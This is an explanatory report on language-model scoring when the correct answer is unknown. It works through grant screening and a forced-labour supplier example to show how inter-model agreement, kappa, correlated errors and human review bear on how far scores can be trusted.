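# Cross-source agreement and human review as safeguards for language-model scoring without ground truth

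## Scoring with language models when the right answer is unknown

In language-model scoring, a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, reads a document and grades it. The grade may be a number, such as 1 to 6 for a grant application, or a class, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for an online comment. Funders, companies and public bodies score documents this way mostly because they receive more than their staff can read. They often lack ground truth, the correct answer for a case, known independently of the scoring system. A foundation sorting 500 biomedical proposals, for example, neither has nor can buy the equivalent of the answer key a teacher uses to mark a multiple-choice test.

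Organisations that use language models to score cases without knowing the right answer rely on three safeguards. They compare several sources and take agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. A source is anything that gives a verdict or evidence on a case, such as a model, a reworded prompt, a document, a database or a person. They also flag cases, sending them to a person when there is some sign of doubt, such as a disagreement between two models. Finally, they have people check scores before acting on them. How much these safeguards can establish depends on how the score is produced and why the right answer is unknown.

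### From documents to a decision

Much can go wrong while documents are being gathered, before any scoring starts. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*, Capozzi and Helbing (2026) worked with seven years of the Swiss commercial gazette, about seven million notices in German, French or Italian, with the facts about any one company scattered among them. On 60 test questions, the best system using ordinary text search had a mean correctness score of 0.26, while a system that could follow links between companies, people and events scored 0.83. Both systems used the same gazette, so a model can misjudge a company because the search missed the relevant notice.

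The prompt is the instruction to the model, and the rubric lists the criteria. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six freely downloadable models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. They took the rubric from the funder's published criteria, which include ethics and costs. But they had only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application, so the models had to grade some qualities from text that mostly did not cover them. The best model scored each application ten times, under ten different prompt wordings, and the researchers averaged the results because a model may give the same application a 4 on one reading and a 5 on the next.

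In many systems, the model gives a reason along with its score. *Judging by the Rules* (2025) describes a model that its developers trained to cite the relevant legal criteria when it assesses modern slavery statements, the reports in which large companies set out what they do about forced labour among their suppliers. A human checker can then look up the cited criteria. Other systems give no reasons. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds health research, screens proposals with three small language models that it trained on past proposals and their peer-review scores. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) explains that these models have no criteria and rely on statistical similarities to earlier proposals. The team can rerun a model with one section of the text left out to see whether the result changes,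 which is helpful but much less informative than a reason.

A threshold then turns the score into an action. At "la Caixa", peer-review scores run from 1 to 8, and in 2023 each model sorted new proposals into three classes, the lowest corresponding to past scores below 5.54. A proposal became a candidate for removal only if all three models put it in that class. Data alone cannot determine where to set such a threshold. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the cutoff a policy determination. In *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains*, Wang, Montabon and Rozier (2025) score news articles for relevance to forced labour. They chose their threshold based on how large a dataset they wanted and what share of articles they expected to be relevant.

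In the 2023 call, the "la Caixa" models marked 98 of 493 proposals for removal, and two experienced reviewers checked each one. If either had a reasonable doubt about removing a proposal, it went on to peer review. The reviewers sent 35 on and confirmed the removal of the other 63. By contrast, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that CRANE, a research network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation, used an AI tool to reject half of the applications to a cybersecurity call before anyone had read them.

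The last step, where it exists, is appeal. CRANE promised to reassess every application after a backlash from academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Reassessment is a partial remedy, but applicants can't rely on a backlash to get it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that researchers must be able to contest a removal, partly because the human check is shallow. Yet the “la Caixa” Foundation, in its guidelines for the 2026 call, rules out any redress or appeal against dismissal at the eligibility stage, which is the stage the paper says the AI screening enhances.

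### Four ways for the answer to be missing

Sometimes the outcome is not known until years after the decision, as when a funder chooses among vaccine projects. Even once known, it may be a poor guide to whether the choice was right. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable vaccine idea that its developers had to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

In other settings, the outcome is known only for the cases that somebody accepted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation. The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening of proposals is another example. In 2022 the Foundation ran its models alongside the ordinary process without letting them affect it, so every eligible proposal still went to peer review. One proposal that the models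 had marked for removal, and that two reviewers had agreed to discard, won funding. When the screening went live in 2023, the 63 discarded proposals got no peer review, so the Foundation could not detect a similar mistake among them.

Retraining can make wrong rejections more common. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect future versions of the models to learn from discarded proposals as members of the bottom group "despite having no score", with human experts curating the data. Unless those experts catch the errors, the models will learn to repeat them. An organisation also can't make up for the missing outcomes of rejected proposals by testing its system only on accepted ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) points out, for medical prognosis, that cases with known outcomes are a non-random sample because earlier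 human decisions determined which cases have one.

A third possibility is that the right answer exists but costs too much to find. To establish whether a factory uses forced labour, an inspector has to travel there, get past whatever the managers have arranged, and talk to workers who may be afraid to answer. No public body can do this for thousands of suppliers. Relying on existing data is cheaper, but Wang and colleagues note that the available data on illicit supply chains are sparse and often deliberately corrupted to hide what is going on.

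Finally, people may disagree about what the score means. One reader may find a comment toxic while another finds it merely rude. Guerdan and colleagues observe that the verdict can depend on cultural context, and that a single careful rater may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If the form allows only one answer, the rater's doubt goes unrecorded. More time or investigation would not help, since there may be no single fact to find.

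Real cases combine these problems. In grant review, outcomes are delayed and selective, and the experts also disagree. Reviewers' rankings in the UK data had a correlation of only 0.24 with one another, where 0 means no relation between two rankings and 1 means they are identical.

### Human labels as reference labels

When the right answer is unknown, organisations usually collect human judgments on some cases and measure the model against them. Each judgment is a reference label, a standard of comparison that may itself be wrong. An accuracy figure based on these labels therefore measures how often the model agrees with them, which may differ from how often it is right.

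Thelwall and colleagues treat the average reviewer score as the correct answer, or the best approximation to it, but acknowledge that nobody can know how good reviewers are at picking the best proposals. Their best model had a rank correlation of 0.26 with that average and 0.19 with individual reviewers. Someone choosing the better of two proposals by the model's score would agree with the reviewers' average between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

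The 61% figure doesn't show whether the model or the reviewers are judging badly. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if the reviewers' average is noisy, the model may be better at spotting good proposals than the figure suggests. It may also be worse if it has absorbed the reviewers' prejudices, because it would then match their scores for reasons unrelated to the proposals' quality.

Guerdan and colleagues split the variation in human ratings into genuine differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making people choose one option when they find two acceptable. Reducing all of this to one "gold label" per item can lead to choosing a worse model. They had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text and compared ways of choosing the best rater. The model that ranked first under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after accounting for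 the ambiguity.

Reference labels can also come from a model. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running automated systems for contract review, compliance checks and code grading. For the code-grading test set, senior engineers scored 15 of 54 software directories, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores, on average, scored the other 39. Wahi was not happy about this but says the alternative was to have no test set. In a compliance task, one corrupted label led an optimiser (a second model that rewrites the first one's instructions to improve its results) to delete correct rules to match the label.

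### When weak evidence passes for strong

Weak evidence is a problem only when a decision requires more certainty than the evidence provides. A score that picks the reviewers' favourite 57% to 61% of the time is good enough for deciding which proposals to read first, but much too unreliable for rejecting one permanently.

Some laws explicitly tie the action to the level of certainty. US customs can order goods detained on reasonable suspicion that they were made with forced labour (Foley & Lardner, *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain*, 2026), but that suspicion would not be enough to convict the factory's owner. Scoring pipelines tend to lose the level of certainty when they apply a threshold. A proposal that only just falls into the bottom class gets the same mark as one that undoubtedly belongs there, and the person who acts on the mark may never see the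 difference.

### The supplier example

Suppose a public body has 10,000 reports about suppliers and wants to find signs of forced labour in them. The task is realistic enough, since King & Spalding, in *Heightened Risks to Companies from Spread of Forced Labor Import Bans* (2026), count import bans in at least 49 countries and jurisdictions. Suppose also that 500 of the reports are of real concern, meaning that a full investigation would confirm the concern. Three language models read every report, and each flags 80% of the 500 and clears 90% of the rest.

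Four terms help describe how well each of these models performs. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are concerning, here 5%. Sensitivity is the share of concerning cases that the model marks, here 80%. Specificity is the share of clean cases that it clears, here 90%. Precision is the share of marked cases that are concerning, and calculating it takes a small table.

| | Of concern | Clean | Total |
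|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Cleared | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model marks 1,350 reports, and 400 of them are of concern, so precision is about 30%. Seven in ten marked suppliers have done nothing wrong. Precision is this low despite the 80% and 90% figures because clean reports outnumber concerning ones by nineteen to one, so 10% of the clean reports is more than 80% of the concerning ones. Precision changes with prevalence even when the model stays the same. It would be 67% if 20% of the reports were of concern, and under 8% if 1% were.

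A mark therefore raises the chance of a real problem sixfold, from 5% to 30%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence for cancelling a contract. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because the model is right on 89.5% of reports, while a model that cleared every report would be right on 95% and find no problems.

The public body cannot draw up this table because it does not know which 500 reports belong in the first column. It sees only 1,350 marked reports and 8,650 cleared ones, and it cannot detect the 100 concerning reports among those cleared unless staff also read some of them at random. Real projects have the same problem. Wang and colleagues collected 125 incidents of forced labour from news articles, all of them positive cases. A researcher can use such a collection to estimate how many true cases a model catches, but calculating specificity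 or precision also requires known negative cases. One fix they suggest is to have the same language model sort through the discarded articles to supply those cases, but this would again use a model's judgment in place of ground truth.

### Counting agreement

What the public body can always count is how often two models agree. The raw percentage misleads when most cases are clean, since two models that rarely mark anything will agree most of the time whatever they do. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

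$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one marks a case. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Suppose two models, stricter than those in the supplier example, each mark 5% of the 10,000 reports and agree on 93% of all the reports. If each had placed its marks at random, both would mark a given report with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would clear it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore only (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26.

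Each model marks 500 reports, but only 150 of these are the same, so when one model marks a report, the other also marks it 30% of the time. Nearly all of the 93% agreement comes from reports that neither model marked. Kappa corrects for the agreement that comes from marking few cases, but not for shared errors, so two models that make the same mistakes for the same reason will have a high kappa.

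## What agreement between models shows

Kappa measures how far two models agree beyond chance. Concluding that they are right takes a further argument, that independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. For the same reason, police tend to believe two witnesses who have never met but describe the same car leaving a robbery.

For a panel of models scoring the same case, the argument has three premises. The first is that each model does better than chance, so its verdict is evidence. The second is that the models' errors are independent, so one model's mistake does not make another model more likely to make the same one. The third is that the models answer the same question, since otherwise matching verdicts may be about different things. If all three premises are true, a unanimous verdict is much stronger evidence than a single model's verdict.

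### Three independent marks

In the supplier example, 500 reports are of concern and 9,500 are clean, so before any model has read a report, the odds that it is of concern are 1 to 19. Each model marks 80% of the concerning reports and 10% of the clean ones. A mark is therefore eight times as common among concerning reports, and by Bayes' rule each mark multiplies the odds by 8. After one, two and three marks the odds are:

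$$\frac{1}{19} \times 8 = \frac{8}{19}, \qquad \frac{1}{19} \times 8^2 = \frac{64}{19}, \qquad \frac{1}{19} \times 8^3 = \frac{512}{19}$$

Odds of 8 to 19 are a probability of 8/27, or 30%, which is the precision of a single model's mark. A second model's mark raises the probability to 77%, and a third raises it to 96%.

The figure of 8 comes from all the reports, though, and the calculation applies it to reports that another model has already marked. This is valid only if the models are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one model's errors don't help predict another's. The models should still agree often because they are reading the same facts, but the assumption fails if they tend to be misled by the same reports, as real models often are.

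The 96% applies only to reports that all three models mark. The full set of combinations looks like this (the half reports are there because these are averages):

| Verdicts | Of concern | Clean | Share of concern |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three mark | 256 | 9.5 | 96% |
| Two mark, one clears | 192 | 256.5 | 43% |
| One marks, two clear | 48 | 2,308.5 | 2% |
| All three clear | 4 | 6,925.5 | 0.06% |

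A public body that acted only on unanimous marks would almost always be right, but it would miss 244 of the 500 concerning reports. Marks are much weaker evidence when the models disagree. Even if two of the three models mark a report as a "concern", it is more likely to be clean.

These models are ideal for the argument from agreement, even though any two of them agree on only 81% of the reports, with a kappa of about 0.20, which most researchers would call poor. If they agreed much more often without becoming more accurate, they would be making more of the same mistakes. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same mix of high raw agreement and low kappa for three real models judging a rare category. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because, when labels are very uneven, it can be very low even if raters agree on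 almost everything. Kappa doesn't directly measure how far an organisation can trust a unanimous verdict.

### Does each model beat chance?

For this argument, a model beats chance if it marks concerning reports more often than clean ones. This is a weak requirement, and current models usually meet similar ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models judge which of two answers was better and compared the models' verdicts with existing human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, the models matched the human labels 79% to 85% of the time.

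Kappa on the same benchmark was only 0.38 to 0.51, which is 34 to 41 points below each model's raw percentage. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, is too small to explain the gap. They take it to be about one third because there are three possible verdicts (the first answer, the second, or a tie), but at that level a raw figure of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. A more likely cause is that the raw percentage leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 means that a model matched the humans on about 65% of all comparisons, which is well above one third but also well below 85%.

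MT-Bench is a weak test because people can reasonably prefer different answers. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, which has 350 items with one objectively correct answer each. The models' accuracy there ranged from 65% to 96%. All 21 beat chance, but some only modestly. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so an organisation that picks its panel from a public ranking still has little idea how reliable the panel's scores will be on its own documents. These tests date from March and April 2026, and newer models probably do better on questions with a clear answer.

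A good average can also hide a type of case that the models usually get wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read transcripts of maths tutoring and said why a pupil had gone wrong. Human coders judged six of the cases to be procedural slips, where the pupil chose the right method but made a mistake carrying it out. For these cases, only 22% of the models' verdicts were procedural slips, and 61% were conceptual gaps, meaning a wrong idea about the mathematics. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases. But if models tend to make the same mistake on some type of case, adding more of them to the panel makes the wrong answer look more certain.

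### Do the models answer the same question?

Models given the same instructions may still measure different things. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from seven developers identical definitions and scales for thirteen measures, including sentiment, integrity and political risk. The models scored the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives of large US companies take questions from analysts. On average, two models' rankings of the calls had a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.76 for innovation, but only 0.32 for integrity.

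For example, on a November 2024 call, the managers of Best Buy, an electronics retailer, discussed how import tariffs might affect their prices. OpenAI's model scored the call's political risk at 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs in its reasons but gave a score of 0.00. The models differed on whether tariffs count as political risk, which the definition evidently didn't settle.

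Qwen and Anthropic's model gave more than 99% of the calls a political risk of exactly 0.00, following an instruction to return zero if the text made no explicit reference to such risk. The other five models found some risk in 12% to 42% of the same calls. A panel of just Qwen and Anthropic's model would have agreed on nearly every call, but that agreement would have been no evidence about any particular company.

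Boustanifar and Mansouri tried to improve agreement by asking a more precise question. They told the models to count specific items (names, places, dates, sums of money and so on) and divide by the number of words. The correlation fell to 0.23, the lowest of all thirteen measures. The median count of specific items was 12 for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's, so the models were clearly counting different things. The models also miscounted the words, with totals that ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the correlation rose to 0.47, so some of the disagreement came from miscounted words rather than from interpretation.

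Newer models agree more closely. On a sample of 250 calls, Boustanifar and Mansouri compared the OpenAI and Google models with their September 2026 successors. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the counting task and from 0.68 to 0.73 on how clearly managers answered. On sentiment it was already 0.91 and barely changed. Agreement on the counting task improved because the newer models count items more consistently and estimate text length much better, but 0.61 is still low for a task with an explicit rule.

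Models may also give the same score for different reasons. The researchers measured how close in meaning the models' written reasons were, on a scale where 1 means identical, and got averages between 0.41 and 0.73 depending on the measure. Even for sentiment, where the scores matched best, the average was 0.69. The researchers consider this low, but that is hard to judge without knowing how similar two human analysts' reasons would be, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its score. Still, anyone who treats a unanimous verdict as three separate confirmations of one finding should read the reasons, since the models may be citing different passages.

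### Stable rankings and unstable levels

Some models are stricter than others, just as two teachers may rank the same essays in the same order while one marks every essay one grade lower. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used.

Boustanifar and Mansouri split the variation in scores into three parts to separate strictness from other disagreement. On average, 34% came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, 33% from some models scoring higher overall than others, and 32% from particular models scoring particular calls differently. The share from agreed differences between calls was 74% for sentiment, 13% for integrity, and 4% for the counting task.

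They then asked how far averaging the seven models would help. Write $\sigma^2_c$ for the common part, $\sigma^2_m$ for strictness, $\sigma^2_r$ for the remainder, and $k$ for the number of models. The reliability of the averaged ranking, $G$, and of the averaged level, $\Phi$, are:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_r/k}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_m/k + \sigma^2_r/k}$$

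Strictness does not affect $G$, the reliability of the ranking, because a strict model lowers every call's score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. It does affect $\Phi$, the reliability of the level, because a different set of seven models might be stricter or more lenient overall. With all seven models, $G$ reached 0.80 for ten of the thirteen measures, but $\Phi$ reached it for only five. For the uncertainty measure, $G$ was 0.90 and $\Phi$ was 0.65.

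A funder that only wants to know which applications to read first can average the scores from several models and use the resulting order. This works less well for a funder with a fixed cutoff, because replacing one of the models might change which applicants fall below it, even if their applications stay the same.

Models do not always agree more on rankings than on scores, however. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, had three models judge 200 samples and found that they agreed about as much on the order as on the scores. Differences in strictness therefore explained little of their disagreement, and adjusting for them would not have helped. These formulas also count anything the models share towards reliability, including a mistake if all seven misread a call in the same way.

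### What a disagreement means

When one model flags a supplier report and another clears it, neither has necessarily made a mistake. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that a mismatch between a model and a human label can mean the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible answer.

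Thirteen models and three doctoral students labeled texts from 14 political science studies under the same instructions. The models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the students. The measure of model disagreement runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly split. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not. For one study, the researchers then wrote a clearer rule for the same texts, and agreement among the students, on a chance-corrected scale like kappa, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Since the texts hadn't changed, much of the earlier disagreement must have come from the original rule.

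Boustanifar and Mansouri reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They reason that if the models disagreed because the calls were ambiguous, investors and analysts should have disagreed after those calls too. They looked at analysts' forecasts, trading volume, price swings and other signs of disagreement, and found no significant link. But analysts disagree about future earnings, which may be no harder to predict when a call leaves it unclear whether the company values teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues compared models with people doing the same task, which is a better test of whether the text is ambiguous.

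Precise rules helped in one study and failed in the other, probably because a precise rule helps only if the models can carry it out. Most of the recent models that Nakamura and colleagues tested came closer to the students under the clearer rule, but two small, older ones did worse. In the earnings-call study, the rule required word counts that the models couldn't produce.

Sometimes no clearer rule exists, because some texts make several points at once. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a proposed US regulation about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Each model matched 93% to 96% of 150 human labels for whether a comment supported or opposed the regulation. When the models had to name each comment's main argument in a word or two, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments.

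That result is partly due to the models generating their own labels, with well over a hundred themes per model. When the researchers supplied 17 categories written by nutrition experts, all four models agreed on 29.9% of the comments. They still chose different themes for 61%, and for the remaining 9% they disagreed about whether the comment was for or against the rule.

In one comment, a convenience-store worker wrote that the required stock levels would cause perishable food to spoil. One model labelled the comment "small store burden", another "inventory waste", and two others "small business impact". Each label fits, and rereading the comment would not show which is correct. The choice still matters because an official who sees only a tally of themes may learn either that shops fear for their business or that food will go to waste.

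Najera and colleagues argue that the experts' categories suppressed this kind of disagreement without resolving it. That is plausible for the convenience-store comment, but it can't explain all the disagreement. Accuracy on themes, measured against the 150 human labels, ranged from 41% for Mistral's model to 70% for Google's. One person's reading is a shaky standard, but so large a gap between models given the same comments and categories suggests that some of them were making plain mistakes. A reviewer has to read the comment to tell which kind of disagreement is behind a split.

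### Agreement without validity

When a question has one right answer, two models that disagree cannot both be right, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. In the supplier example, any two models disagree on about 19% of the reports, and each is wrong on 10.5%, for a total of 21%. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because two models can agree on every report and be wrong about all of them.

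Researchers distinguish reliability, whether repeated or parallel measurements match, from validity, whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Boustanifar and Mansouri call agreement between models "necessary but not sufficient for validity". The same is true of agreement between repeated runs of one model. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992. But it was consistently favouring an answer's position, and when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of the JudgeBench ones.

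The tutoring study shows the same problem in models from different developers. Two human coders each labelled 100 excerpts, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels. Cohn and colleagues found that the three models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the settled human labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote among the models scored 0.57 against the human labels, no better than the best single model.

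The human labels may also be wrong, since the coders' kappa before they conferred was 0.59 and the researchers had deliberately picked many hard cases. But wrong labels can't easily explain the disagreement over one excerpt. The pupil had correctly worked out two steps of a division when the transcript became unintelligible, so nobody could know the final answer. The coders declined to give a diagnosis, while all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

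Models do not always agree this closely. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), the models agreed with one another less than human coders did on all six features they had to identify. An organisation therefore can't assume that its panel will agree, or that agreement is a sign of accuracy.

Researchers sometimes still treat agreement between models as evidence that their scores are right. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, looked at three human evaluations of text-writing systems, each repeated by two teams whose results contradicted each other. Groups of language models scored the same systems. Their scores agreed strongly with one another and, on nearly every measure, supported the same team's results as the original study did. Huidrom and Belz conclude that this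 team's results are more reliable.

The models may well be right. In an evaluation of meeting summaries, the team they contradicted had rated two automatic systems above the summaries written by people, which suggests that something went wrong. But that rating would be suspicious even without the models' scores. The models' agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because the nine groups that scored the summaries were drawn from only six models. Each group had four members, so any two groups shared at least two.

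## Why models and documents repeat the same errors

The groups of models that Huidrom and Belz compared had members in common, so one model's mistake could affect several groups' scores. Models from different makers can also make the same mistakes, and documents can repeat each other's errors. In the supplier example, the 96% precision of a unanimous mark assumes that each model's mark is independent evidence. If the models share errors, the second and third marks add much less evidence.

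### Conditional independence

The assumption behind the 96%, conditional independence, has an exact form. Write $A$ for "the first model marks the report", $B$ for "the second model marks the report", and $T$ for the true answer, which is either "of concern" or "clean". Two models are conditionally independent if, for both values of $T$:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid T) = P(A \mid T) \times P(B \mid T)$$

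For three models to fail independently, the probability that all three fail together must also equal the product of their individual failure rates. Models can be independent in every pair and still all fail together more often than that.

Each model in the supplier example wrongly marks 10% of the clean reports. If the models' errors are independent, a given pair wrongly marks the same clean report 1% of the time, and all three do so 0.1% of the time, or on an average of 9.5 of the 9,500 clean reports.

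Hard cases are enough to make models err together more often than they would by chance, even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose half of the clean reports are straightforward and every model gets them right, while the other half are ambiguous and each model independently gets 20% of them wrong. Each model still errs on 10% of the clean reports. But two models err together on 2% of them (half of 0.2 × 0.2), twice the 1% expected if errors were independent across all clean reports. Three models err together on 0.4%, four times the expected 0.1%.

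Buying models from different companies, rewording the prompt or searching a second database does not make errors conditionally independent, because the verdicts can still tend to be wrong on the same cases. An organisation can test for independence directly by comparing the models' errors on cases with known answers. Without such cases, it has to rely on statistical models of how the verdicts depend on one another, which require their own assumptions.

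### The supplier example with shared errors

In the dependent version of the supplier example, every model is exactly as accurate as before, but 475 of the clean reports (5%) fool all three, and all three miss the same 50 concerning reports (10%). The 475 might mention a region known for forced labour in connection with a factory somewhere else. The 50 might describe confiscated passports as "document storage". The models make their remaining errors independently, which means that each wrongly marks about 5.3% of the other clean reports and misses about 11.1% of the other concerning ones. The results, rounded to whole reports, are:

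| Verdicts | Of concern | Clean | Share of concern | Share if errors are independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three mark | 316 | 476 | 40% | 96% |
| Two mark, one clears | 119 | 71 | 63% | 43% |
| One marks, two clear | 15 | 1,279 | 1% | 2% |
| All three clear | 51 | 7,674 | 0.7% | 0.06% |

The models now all agree on 85% of the reports instead of 72%, and the kappa between any two of them rises from 0.20 to 0.58. Of the panel's 792 unanimous marks, 316 are right and 476 are wrong, but a public body that sees only the verdicts would think this panel much more reliable than the independent one. Three marks from this panel multiply the odds of a real problem by about 12.6, compared with 8 for a single mark and 512 for three independent marks, so the second and third models add very little.

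A two-to-one vote for "concern" is now right more often than a unanimous one, because all 475 shared false alarms are unanimous. Real causes are unlikely to produce the same error in every model every time, so this reversal may not occur in practice. But a rule that acts only on unanimous marks will always act on any false alarms that all the models share. Unanimous clearances also become less reliable. They now include 51 of the 500 concerning reports instead of 4, and nobody is likely to read those reports again.

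### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest measurement of shared errors so far in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, so shared correct answers could not inflate the result. Among the 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% for random choices. Among the 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

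Using models from different vendors helps only a little. In the set of 71, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. Company mattered more in the set of 349, where a shared company added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and the same difference in accuracy about 5. Some of the accuracy effect may be harmless, since Kim and colleagues point out that better models may choose the wrong options that are closest to being right. Models from different vendors can also make nearly identical errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

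Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for a job. If 20 firms picked interviewees at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so 20% is not an error rate. Still, an applicant who tries 20 such firms has far fewer than 20 independent chances.

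A second simulation let each firm hire only one person and used the researchers' own ratings as the reference labels. Firms did worst when they all used the same model and best when they used recent models from different companies. Those recent models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Shared errors were even more common on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reliably identify which one.

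In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.746, and the vote scored ten points above that average. Voting can therefore help an organisation that has no answer key and may not know which of its models is best. The paper goes a little too far in concluding that reliability has to come from better models or from giving them the legal texts, and not from consensus. Shared errors did make the gain much smaller than it would be in theory, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. Adding weaker models can also make a panel less accurate, because several of them with correlated errors can outvote a strong one, as *RAL2M* (2026) notes.

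All these counts assume that the answer key is right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with more than 12,000 questions, and found seven questions on which at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. An organisation should therefore check the human label as well when its whole panel contradicts it. Such cases were rare, though. On most of the 160 questions that every model missed, the models did not all choose the same answer.

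### Common causes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious cause. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models from different makers answered questions about 300 writing systems. The models knew different scripts well, but they overestimated and underestimated the same features by similar amounts. The study attributes this to the web text all four learned from. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty labs to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". When choosing a condiment, 91% of the models that didn't say ketchup said mustard. These questions have no wrong answer, so they show shared habits rather than shared errors. Still, a model unsure about a supplier report probably falls back on similar habits.

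Model family is a second cause, since a company may build several products on one base model, but it explains less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The two same-family pairs of models had an error correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the errors became more correlated, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

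A shared prompt can also lead every model to the same mistake. If the rubric says to ignore anything the report does not state outright, every model that follows it will miss forced labour described in euphemisms. Rewording the prompt does little to prevent this. Kohli tried a new wording, a reversed order of labels and a setting that makes answers more random, and the average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

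Repeated runs of one model can also agree on a wrong answer. Bradley removed the passages that contained the answers to nine questions, then asked an OpenAI model each question 1,200 times. On three of the questions, the model gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that on hard questions, a majority vote among repeated answers can be less accurate than a single answer.

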